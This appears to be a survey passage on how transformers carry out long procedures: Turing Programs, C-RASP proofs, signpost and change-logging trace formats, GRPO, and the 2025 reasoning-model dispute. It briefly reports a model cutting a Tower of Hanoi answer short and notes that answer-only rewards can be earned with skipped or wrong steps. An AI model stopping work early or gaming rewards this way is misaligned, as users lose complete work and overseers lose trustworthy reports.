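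Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer with Hard-ALiBi to copy strings of up to 50 random letters, and it copied strings of up to 1,000 almost perfectly. Transformers with rotary encoding did far worse on longer strings, and Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately. To check how the model copied, they planted repeated sequences in the strings. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five, which suggests that the model was looking up about five tokens at a time.

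Hou and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 150 million parameters from scratch. For addition, six of the 16 attention heads in each layer were limited to windows of one to six tokens.

### Results at longer lengths

| Task | What grows | Longest in training | Longer test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Digits in each number | 50 | 100 | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | Digits in the other number | 50 | 100 | 97.1% |
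| Multiplication by a three-digit number | Digits in the other number | 50 | 100 | 96.8% |
| Gradient descent | Data points | 50 | 80 | Over 95% |
| Arithmetic programs | Lines of calculation | 50 | 80 | Over 97% |

In multiplication by a three-digit number, a step can be large. The first line for 4324 × 135 contains the whole product 4 × 135 = 540, and the model then writes 0 and carries 54. In the gradient descent task, the model adjusts two weights after each data point to fit a linear formula. An answer counts as correct if both weights are within 0.02 of the right values. The last task, which Hou and colleagues added in the version they published in 2025, uses programs without loops in which each line adds, subtracts or multiplies two small whole numbers.

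Addition also worked when the two numbers had different lengths, with at least 98% accuracy for every tested combination of lengths between 17 and 92 digits. However, results on longer sums varied considerably among five models with different random starting weights.

Other methods have gone further on addition, such as position coupling, which generalized from 30-digit to 200-digit numbers. Turing Programs are appealing because one model design and one style of scratchpad work for several tasks, although someone still has to write the steps for each. *The Imitation Game* applies the idea to large language models, using computer programs to write chain-of-thought text that imitates a Turing machine.

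To test the claim that the method suits any algorithm, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and so 75 rules. Models trained on tapes of up to 50 symbols predicted the next tape almost perfectly for tapes two to three times as long. The results were significantly worse when they replaced Hard-ALiBi with another encoding or left out the written transition and tape.

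This test covered only one step of each machine. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate over many steps and that some machines may be much harder than random ones. Evidence for whole calculations comes from the other tasks, where the model had to produce every line itself.

### The cost of copying the tape

For two n-digit numbers, the remaining digits and partial answers total 1.5n(n + 1), as in the format of Nye and colleagues. With carries and punctuation, the trace has about

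1.5n² + 7.5n

tokens, which is roughly 4,100 for 50-digit numbers and 15,800 for 100-digit numbers.

The model's context window held only 500 tokens. Once the text exceeded that, the model received only the most recent part, so earlier steps disappeared, as in an inductive scratchpad. The longest line of a 100-digit sum has about 207 tokens, so the line the model was copying was still in the window. The model therefore added 100-digit numbers without ever processing more text at once than it had in training.

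One long sum in fifty fails, but the copying still seems very reliable per token. If errors were independent and any error spoiled the answer, 98% accuracy on sums of 15,800 tokens would require no more than about one error in 780,000 tokens.

Copying a tape of S symbols at each of T steps produces about T × S tokens. The addition format keeps T small by marking a digit in each number in the same step. A machine with one head would have to travel back and forth between the numbers, which takes about 2n² moves for n-digit numbers. For 100-digit numbers, that is 20,000 moves on a tape of about 200 symbols, or about 4 million tokens. The format that worked therefore condenses a Turing machine's steps instead of following them literally. Hou and colleagues concede that their traces can still be too long and cumbersome for practical use. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And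 How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later format that records only the changes to the tape.

### The proof and its restriction

Hou and colleagues also prove that a program in RASP, the language RASP-L is derived from, can simulate a Turing machine by looking up strings of n symbols. The program needs no arithmetic on positions. The number of lines in it grows linearly with n, and the number of steps it can simulate grows exponentially with n.

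The proof has two conditions. The head must stay within the cells that the input occupies, which adding padding can ensure, and no string of n symbols may occur twice on the tape. If one did, the lookup would find two matches, as it would when searching for a single 3 in the copying example.

The ban on repeats is a serious restriction. A machine that erases part of its tape can break it by leaving a row of identical blanks, and a number like 1111111111 also breaks it. Any tape that is long enough must repeat a string, however carefully it is chosen, because there are only 10ⁿ strings of n digits. With n = 5, every number of more than 100,004 digits contains a repeat. For binary numbers, the limit is 36 digits. A larger n raises these limits but requires a larger program.

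For this reason, Kraus and colleagues call the restriction "incompatible with full Turing completeness", meaning the ability to carry out every computation a Turing machine can. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) likewise calls the condition unrealistic for very long inputs, and notes that the construction is a RASP program, not an actual transformer. The proof also does not show whether training would find such a solution.

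The problem seldom arose in the experiments because their inputs were random. Two random 100-digit numbers contain a repeated five-digit string about 17% of the time, but a repeated six-digit string only about 2% of the time. The 98% accuracy at that length would be consistent with a lookup on six or more digits, though Hou and colleagues did not test this. Numbers made of a single repeated digit would be a much harder test, but random sampling almost never produces them.

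### Learning to move over a grid

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* includes such numbers in its tests. Its learner is a small recurrent network that moves over a two-dimensional grid, one cell at a time, and can rewrite the cell it is on. If x is the symbol in the current cell and h is the network's internal state, then at each step the network calculates

new state = A(x)h,  symbol to write = B(x)h,  move = C(x)h.

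A, B and C are tables of learned weights, with a separate matrix for each symbol. The largest entry in each of the last two results determines the symbol and the direction.

The training data came from hand-written programs that do arithmetic on the grid. The network learned to predict what each program would write and where it would move. The data did not include the programs' internal state, so the network had to learn on its own to remember a carry, for example.

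| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Longest tested, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The tests stopped at these lengths because the graphics processor ran out of memory. The training runs for addition had at most 70 steps, while adding two 2,450-digit numbers takes about 12 million steps. However, each length had few test problems. To pass, a decimal model had to solve ten random problems and all 100 problems in which each number repeats a single digit. The results are also for the best trained models, whose internal states had exactly as many entries as the hand-written program had states.

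The researchers criticize Turing Programs for supplying the state transitions in the training data, which leaves the transformer only a set of rules to memorize. That is fair about the rules, but memorizing 75 rules doesn't solve the problem of copying a long tape. The grid network doesn't have this problem because unchanged symbols stay in place, and the next symbol it needs to read is always in the same cell or a neighboring one.

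### A finite check for every length

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) divides the work in a similar way, using a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that reads both images and text. An ordinary computer program, the runtime, lays out the problem in cells, as on squared paper. It then shows the model a picture of three cells, such as a carry and the two digits below it. In one forward pass, the model gives the result of that step and, where the procedure branches, the next operation. The runtime writes down the result and moves to the next view, with nothing else carried over between steps.

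Training supervises every step directly. Mohsenvand listed all 2,446 views that the procedures can present, with their correct outputs, and trained a small set of additional weights on this list until the model got every view right. The model got only 12 right before this training, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Addition accounts for 242 of the views because the carry cell can be blank or 1, and each of the other two cells can be blank or hold any of ten digits (2 × 11 × 11).

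Because the output depends only on the view, a model that is right on every view is right at every step of a calculation of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then confirmed that the model gives the correct output on all 2,446 views on the laptop that runs it. The correct output scored clearly higher than every alternative, so small numerical differences don't affect the guarantee.

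Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if a step can read the steps before it, as in an ordinary scratchpad. The proof constructs a network with an attention head that pushes slightly toward the wrong answer, and more strongly as the text gets longer. For any finite set of tests, one can adjust the head so that the network passes them all but fails on a longer run. The result doesn't imply that trained transformers contain such a head.

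Sketchpad made no mistakes on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other models, solved 217. The three-problem gap could be chance, but only Sketchpad's answers are guaranteed. Sketchpad also solved all 200 problems in a separate test that included division, square roots and greatest common divisors.

The Lean proof assumes that the runtime, a few hundred lines of conventional code, works correctly. The runtime aligns the columns, copies digits where the procedure requires it and chooses which cells to show. In division, it also controls the main loop.

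### Does the data or the transformer set the limit?

Turing Programs were reliable only up to about twice the training length. They differ from the grid network and Sketchpad mainly in how they store and find symbols. With a Turing Program, the transformer has to copy every unchanged symbol at each step and keep its place while doing so. The grid network and Sketchpad leave the symbols in an external memory and read only one or a few cells at each step. A lack of correct intermediate steps in the training data can't explain the limit, because all three methods learn from them. The individual steps don't seem too hard either, since the transformers applied the rules of random Turing machines correctly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training.

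These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even Sketchpad's model is not a standard transformer, since 18 of its 24 layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of full attention. Malach and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, in which Mamba and a transformer had the same step data and the same pointer tool. Only Mamba learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers. This suggests that the limit comes more from how a transformer finds information in a growing text than from the step data. But the format of the data can ease that limit. Index hints did this for addition by giving the model labels to search for.

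## A proved limit on longer traces, and two changes of format that help

In April 2026, Kraus and colleagues proved a limit on what a transformer can do with traces that it can be expected to learn from short examples and continue at any length. Earlier proofs, from 2023 onward, had seemed to put no limit on what a transformer could do if it wrote enough steps. Kraus and colleagues also proved that labels like those in index hints remove the limit when the trace records changes instead of values.

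### What written steps make possible

These proofs compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits suit this comparison because a transformer also works through a fixed number of parallel layers. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one per length.

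A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of the same fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can check whether a string has at least k ones. Circuits can combine these checks to compute parity. For example, a four-bit string has odd parity if it has at least one 1 but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers, so parity is in TC0, as are multiplication and sorting.

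Some other simple-looking problems are probably outside TC0. One, called S5, is to work out the order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. Another is to evaluate a formula made of nested ANDs, ORs and NOTs. No one has proved that either problem is outside TC0, but most researchers in the field believe it.

A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add for an input of n tokens:

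| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can do, including S5 |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In their construction, the model writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The tape never appears in the text, whereas a Turing Program copies it on every line. To read the current cell, the model adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, then looks for the last time the head was there.

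Other proofs apply to more limited networks. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) notes that even a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed numerical precision can simulate any Turing machine, given a long enough context and trace. Brösamle and Eckstein prove a version in which each weight has one of three values, but the number of layers has to grow as the logarithm of the number of steps.

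All these results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A mathematician can choose weights by hand so that attention goes only to the highest-scoring tokens and lookups work at any distance. Training only has to produce weights that fit short examples, and Anil and colleagues' parity models fit theirs with a method that failed on longer strings.

### A language for procedures that extend to longer inputs

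Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used a language called RASP-L to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so no one could prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with an extended version of C-RASP, a small language based on counting.

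A C-RASP program computes a value at every position in a text. It can test which token is there, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. If the transformer has position encodings, the program can also look back a fixed number of tokens and use patterns of positions that repeat at regular intervals. To check whether a string contains `ab`, for example, it marks each b that comes right after an a, counts the marks and tests whether there is at least one. It can't calculate a number, such as 37, and then use it to go to that position.

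Huang, Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens and is nearly as simple as possible. Their measure of simplicity penalizes extra layers and attention heads, large weights, and attention that depends on long distances. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens once n is large enough. The proof works because only finitely many procedures fall below any given level of complexity. Each wrong one fails on some finite input, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

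The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds from some length onward without giving that length. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first estimates, for networks with one or two layers. They look for a length N such that two transformers that nearly agree on all inputs of up to N tokens must nearly agree on longer ones too. For each long input, they construct a short one that leads both networks to almost the same output. For one layer, it is enough for N to be of the order of the larger of

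2^(p/γ)  and  L²Δ⁷V⁶τ²/ε².

In this formula, p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and any lower one, and L measures the size of the weights. Positions repeat with period Δ, rules based on distance reach back τ tokens, V is the number of different tokens, and ε is the allowed error. With 100 different tokens, V⁶ alone is a trillion. The formula is an upper bound, so a model may need much shorter examples, but it gives no practical assurance for networks trained on examples a few dozen tokens long.

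C-RASP has predicted training outcomes well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Among 17 languages that a finite automaton can recognize, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to the longer inputs only on those 13. The researchers chose the training settings by accuracy at lengths of up to 100, so the test was not completely blind. Still, every problem they tested is in TC0, so membership in TC0 could not have predicted where the models would generalize. Parity, copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers in ordinary notation are all in TC0 but have no C-RASP program.

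### The limit with a fixed vocabulary

Kraus and colleagues applied this framework to models that write a trace. They prove that if a C-RASP program can determine every next token of the trace from the text so far, and the vocabulary stays the same at every length, then the problem is in TC0, however long the trace is. The theorem covers transformers with absolute position encodings or none. Kraus and colleagues expect the same limit with rotary encoding and ALiBi, since others have shown that C-RASP can express those transformers too.

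The proof divides the work between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has the input, and Bob has to write the trace. Each step of the program depends on counts, and each count is the total at the end of the input plus whatever the trace has added since. Alice can send Bob these totals and the counts at the last few positions instead of the input itself.

Suppose the input is 1,000 bits long and Alice has to send ten counts. No count is above 1,000, so each takes 10 bits and the whole message takes 100 bits. The message can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different traces, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Many inputs must therefore lead to the same trace, which rules out tasks such as copying the input.

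The number of possible messages grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one entry for each message, without using the trace.

This table also makes the theorem weaker than it may sound. TC0 here allows a different circuit for each length, without requiring a known method for working out the table's entries. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* proves that C-RASP traces can solve any problem a Turing machine can when the input is a single letter repeated, such as deciding whether the number of letters is prime. This is compatible with the theorem because there is only one such input of each length, so a circuit can have the answer built in. The theorem therefore limits how much a trace can depend on the arrangement of the input, but not how much computation the trace can do.

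For a problem outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues conclude that the idealized learner will fail repeatedly as training lengths grow, if the test lengths are far enough beyond them. They don't give a ratio at which this must happen, so the result doesn't rule out a particular model going from 30 steps to 60. It also doesn't apply directly to ordinary training, which doesn't follow the idealized learner's rule, or cover methods that change its conditions, such as position coupling.

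### Two things the trace has to make easy

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that a Turing machine needs and C-RASP can't provide. One is copying an arbitrary string, where repeated symbols can make the model lose track of its position. A trace that copies the whole tape at every step depends on this operation.

The trace can instead record only what the machine writes, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does, but then the model has to find the latest value of a cell. Suppose the machine writes 1, 0, 0 to one cell and 0, 0, 1 to another. Their current values are 0 and 1, but each cell has received two 0s and one 1, so the model can't find the current value by counting. It also can't look back a fixed number of tokens, because the last write may be arbitrarily far back.

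For parity, a change of format is enough to avoid both operations. Instead of giving the running parity after each bit, Kraus and colleagues write a new parity only when it changes, starting from E for even. Since each 1 causes a change and each 0 causes none, the model has to write one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, the trace is E O E O:

| Trace so far | Parity tokens written | Next token |
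|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | E |
| `E` | 1 | O |
| `E O` | 2 | E |
| `E O E` | 3 | O |
| `E O E O` | 4 | None; the trace is complete and the answer is O, odd |

The model alternates between E and O until the number of parity tokens exceeds the number of ones. It doesn't need the positions of the ones. Anil and colleagues' models also counted ones, but they had to learn separately whether each count was odd or even. Here the model only compares two counts, and the same comparison works for counts that did not appear in training.

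### Signposts and changes of value

For a general Turing machine, Kraus and colleagues give each cell of the tape its own name, a signpost token. The input 1101 becomes

`1 c1 1 c2 0 c3 1 c4`

and the trace uses the same names. To move right from `c2`, the model writes `c3`. To find what happened to `c3` earlier, it looks for other places where `c3` occurs, however many cells hold the same symbol. Index hints work in the same way, and the proof explains why they help beyond addition.

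To make the latest value easy to find, the trace records each change from an old value to a new one. A cell's current value is then the one that has arrived once more than it has left, counting the initial value as an arrival. Take a cell that starts at 0:

| What the machine writes | Log of values | Log of changes | Arrivals minus departures, for 0 | For 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 | 0 |
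| 1 | 1 | 0→1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 again | 1 | KEEP | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1→0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0→1 | 0 | 1 |

The model can add up the changes in any order and still get the right value. The KEEP entry matters because a write that changes nothing must not count as an arrival.

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, had found the same distinction in planning, where the task is to check whether a list of actions achieves a goal. In one example, each action either adds a ball of some color to a bag or removes all the balls of that color. If a plan can add a red ball only when the bag has none, and remove red balls only when it has some, the number of additions minus the number of removals shows whether the bag contains red. Without those restrictions, a plan could add two red balls and then remove both in one action, leaving a difference of 1 but no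 red balls in the bag. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to check long plans when every listed effect changes something, but not all long plans without that restriction.

Kraus and colleagues also extend C-RASP to vocabularies that grow with the problem. A program in the extended language, C\*-RASP, can test whether two names are the same or differ by a small fixed amount, but it can't give any particular name a special meaning. They use this language to prove that the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs, if the trace has signposts and logs changes.

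Each step of the trace takes four tokens: the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change. For a one-headed machine adding two 100-digit numbers, the trace is about 80,000 tokens long, plus the answer. It would be about 4 million if it copied the tape at every step.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* avoids the limit in another way, by adding special relative position encodings that let the model turn each input into a unique number. The vocabulary can then stay fixed. But as Kraus and colleagues point out, no one has yet used these encodings in a language model, and the trace may be much longer because the method represents numbers by counting.

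A real model can have only a finite number of signposts. Kraus and colleagues note that N/2 are enough for a context window of N tokens, since each one accompanies an input token. To teach the model all of them from short examples, they start each example's signposts at a random point in the list, as with index hints. This requires choosing the maximum test length in advance.

### A proof about gradient descent

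Language models are usually trained by gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps and is very different from an idealized learner that always finds the simplest fit. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gradient descent for a one-layer transformer with no position encoding. The input is a chain of definitions such as b = −a and c = −b, and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. Every variable in a chain has a different name, so a longer chain needs more names, just as a longer problem needs more signposts.

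How far the model generalizes depends on the operations in the chain. Suppose each operation turns a dial by some number of places. Only one turn takes the dial from 2 to 5, so a model that attends to the wrong definition will usually get the wrong value, and training corrects the mistake. After training on chains of one and two steps, the model can solve chains whose length grows as a power of the vocabulary size.

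If the operations are rearrangements of five objects, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move an object from place 2 to place 5. During training, the model can therefore attend to a wrong definition (a distractor) and still get the right value, so it learns to focus its attention less sharply. That focus is sufficient for chains up to a constant factor longer than those in training, but on much longer chains the extra definitions draw away too much attention.

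Huang, Wen and colleagues also prove that the model can repeatedly double its range by training on its own answers, much as Lee and colleagues' addition models extended theirs one digit at a time. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is probably outside TC0, so this is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer to solve such a problem by writing out steps. But the setting is much simpler than ordinary training, since most of the attention weights stay at zero and the two parts of the network train at separate times. The accuracy in the theorem is also for single steps, assuming all earlier values are correct.

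### Tests at twice the training length

Kraus and colleagues tested their formats with ordinary training, using transformers with 25 million parameters trained from scratch. The models trained on problems of up to length 30 and were tested up to length 60. The tasks were parity, evaluating Boolean formulas, and S5, with one swap of two objects per step. The ordinary traces had neither signposts nor changes.

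| Task | Ordinary trace | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed on longer strings | Changes only: reliable up to twice the training length |
| Boolean formulas | Poor on longer formulas | Signposts: much better |
| S5 | Poor on longer series | Signposts: worked up to 1.7 times the training length; with changes too, better still |

In S5, five objects are in places A to E. The example below starts with a book in A, a cat in B, a hat in C, a dog in D and an apple in E. The ordinary trace and the one with signposts both list all five places after every swap, while the third format logs only the two that changed:

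| Swap | Full state | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| E and A | apple, cat, hat, dog, book | E: apple→book; A: book→apple |
| A and B | cat, apple, hat, dog, book | A: apple→cat; B: cat→apple |
| E and C | cat, apple, book, dog, hat | E: book→hat; C: hat→book |

At the end, the model works out what is in each place by comparing arrivals and departures. In A, the book and the apple have each arrived once and left once, while the cat has arrived and not left.

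To see which errors each format prevents, the researchers examined the first mistake in each trace on a version of the task with only cats and dogs, where several places hold the same kind of object. Signposts greatly reduced mistakes in copying the next swap. On longer series, models without a log of changes mostly failed by updating the state wrongly, and logging changes kept these errors rare. Both effects match what the theory predicts for the two remedies.

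The results on S5 are less certain than those on parity. When the researchers trained on series of up to 50 swaps, only one run with both remedies generalized, and they think too little training may be the reason. In training on S5, they also gave extra weight to the most important tokens, including seven times the normal weight for signposts, because the models could otherwise have trouble learning them. For every task, the results come from the best three runs, which the researchers chose using problems longer than those in training.

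The signposts for Boolean formulas do more than name positions. They number the parts in the order in which the model should evaluate them, and each operator comes with the numbers of the parts it applies to. In `(NOT true) AND false`, the parts are:

| Number | Part | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | – | T |
| 1 | NOT | 0 | F |
| 2 | false | – | F |
| 3 | AND | 1, 2 | F |

The program that inserts these numbers has already worked out the structure of the formula, so the model only has to calculate the values. Some of the improvement may come from this help.

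### Prompting three open models

Kraus and colleagues also tried the formats on three pretrained models without further training: Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They used ordinary numbers as signposts and put five worked examples in each prompt. On Boolean formulas and S5, with lengths from 10 to 30, signposts generally raised accuracy, with larger gains on longer problems. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the required format.

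To test the logging of changes, the researchers gave three models short programs that repeatedly assign constants to variables, and asked for the final values with no written steps. In one version, each line that changed a variable had a comment with the old and new values, such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0`. All three did much better with the comments. But a comment also repeats the new value, which makes the correct answer more prominent. The researchers did not compare these comments with ones that gave only the new value, so the models may have benefited from the repetition without counting any changes.

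## Large pretrained models asked to carry out long procedures

Most of the experiments so far used small models or models trained for a single task. A large pretrained model has been trained on many descriptions of arithmetic, puzzles and computer programs, so it may already be able to carry out a procedure that a small model has to learn from its training examples. But researchers outside the companies that build these models rarely know how long the problems in the training data were, so they can measure how accuracy changes with length but usually can't tell at which length a problem becomes out-of-distribution.

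### Fine-tuning GPT-3 to multiply

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control because they choose the new examples. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 to multiply. One version, trained on about 1.8 million problems, gave the answer directly. Its largest training problems were three digits by three digits and four digits by two. Another version wrote out long multiplication in a scratchpad and was trained on problems of up to three digits by two.

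Both versions were almost perfect on new problems of the sizes used in training. On larger problems, the accuracy of direct prediction dropped sharply, and the scratchpad version failed entirely. The same happened with logic puzzles and a task about choosing numbers from a list. Small networks sometimes begin to generalize long after fitting their training data. Dziri and colleagues therefore also kept training the scratchpad model for 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, but it did no better on larger problems.

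When GPT-3 got a multiplication problem wrong, some of its answer was often still right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. In 38 × 47 = 1786, for example, the final 6 comes from 8 × 7 = 56, and the leading 1 can be guessed from 30 × 40 = 1200. Dziri and colleagues calculated which digits a model could guess this way and found that GPT-3 had learned these patterns, with or without a scratchpad.

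They argue that producing text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle, which step-by-step instructions can't remove. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, since Lee and colleagues' small model and GPT-5 later multiplied long numbers well by writing out the steps. The 2023 failure was specific to one way of writing the steps and training on them.

### Learning to reason from rewards

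A program can supply the correct steps only when someone knows the algorithm. Nye and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to use a scratchpad without supervised steps, and developers now train reasoning models this way. Sinha and colleagues point out that this matters most for long tasks, where human demonstrations would be too expensive.

In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is

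Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

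A model therefore can't start with problems that are far too hard for it. *Frontier Learning* (2026) applies GRPO to puzzles and calculations that a program generates at many levels of difficulty, and tries to pick levels at the edge of what the model can do.

Scratchpad training also gives the model only correct lines to continue from, so it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from whatever it has written and is rewarded if it recovers, which may matter on longer problems. However, a reward for the final answer doesn't check the steps, so a model can earn it with a trace that skips some or gets them wrong.

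### The 2025 dispute over reasoning models

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens.

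Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but almost never solved it with eight or more disks. Across the puzzles, models that answered without writing out long reasoning did as well as reasoning models on small problems and worse on medium ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, though they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

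Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments mostly measured their own design. One objection was that long solutions risk exceeding the output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, this affects only the largest puzzles:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
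| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically none |

Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit. This rules out the limit as the main cause, but the models could still have chosen to stop early.

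The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99% of moves right would go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing within three disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also attributes the collapse to small random errors that accumulate, not to a failure of reasoning. Its prompts included a method for working out any move from its number in binary. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the twelfth move is of the third-smallest disk.

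A constant rate of random errors doesn't explain all the results, though. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average for any number of disks, but Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well in a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves, because a computer running the program would do that.

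The objection about River Crossing is stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs had no solution, and models got no credit for recognizing this. But Claude also failed a solvable puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the puzzle with more than two pairs. If so, accuracy depends on familiarity with the puzzle as well as on the number of moves.

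### Giving the model the plan

To separate not knowing a procedure from slipping while carrying it out, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves nothing to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Suppose that `apple` is 14, `chair` is −6 and `stone` is 25:

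| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's total | Is the update right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `apple` | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| 2 | `chair` | 8 | 9 | No |
| 3 | `stone` | 33 | 34 | Yes, since 9 + 25 = 34 |

The researchers measured whether each update was right given the model's previous total, so an old mistake didn't count again at every later turn. They separately measured how often the model completed the whole task without a mistake. If a model gets almost every first turn right, its later failures must come from execution rather than a lack of knowledge.

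When the models answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The growing history and the mistakes in it both lowered accuracy on single updates.

Larger models overcame the problem of long text, but not the problem of earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were still almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models continue a text in the most likely way, which after a series of wrong totals is to give another wrong total.

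Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favor correct answers over likely continuations. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason, much as an inductive scratchpad helps by hiding old states.

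The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, not even the largest models they tested could handle more than six words. The reasoning models of September 2025 went much further:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
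| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot follow any procedure for more than a few hundred steps. But a model can add numbers in any order, and it can split the list into parts and check each part separately, whereas every move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the moves before it.

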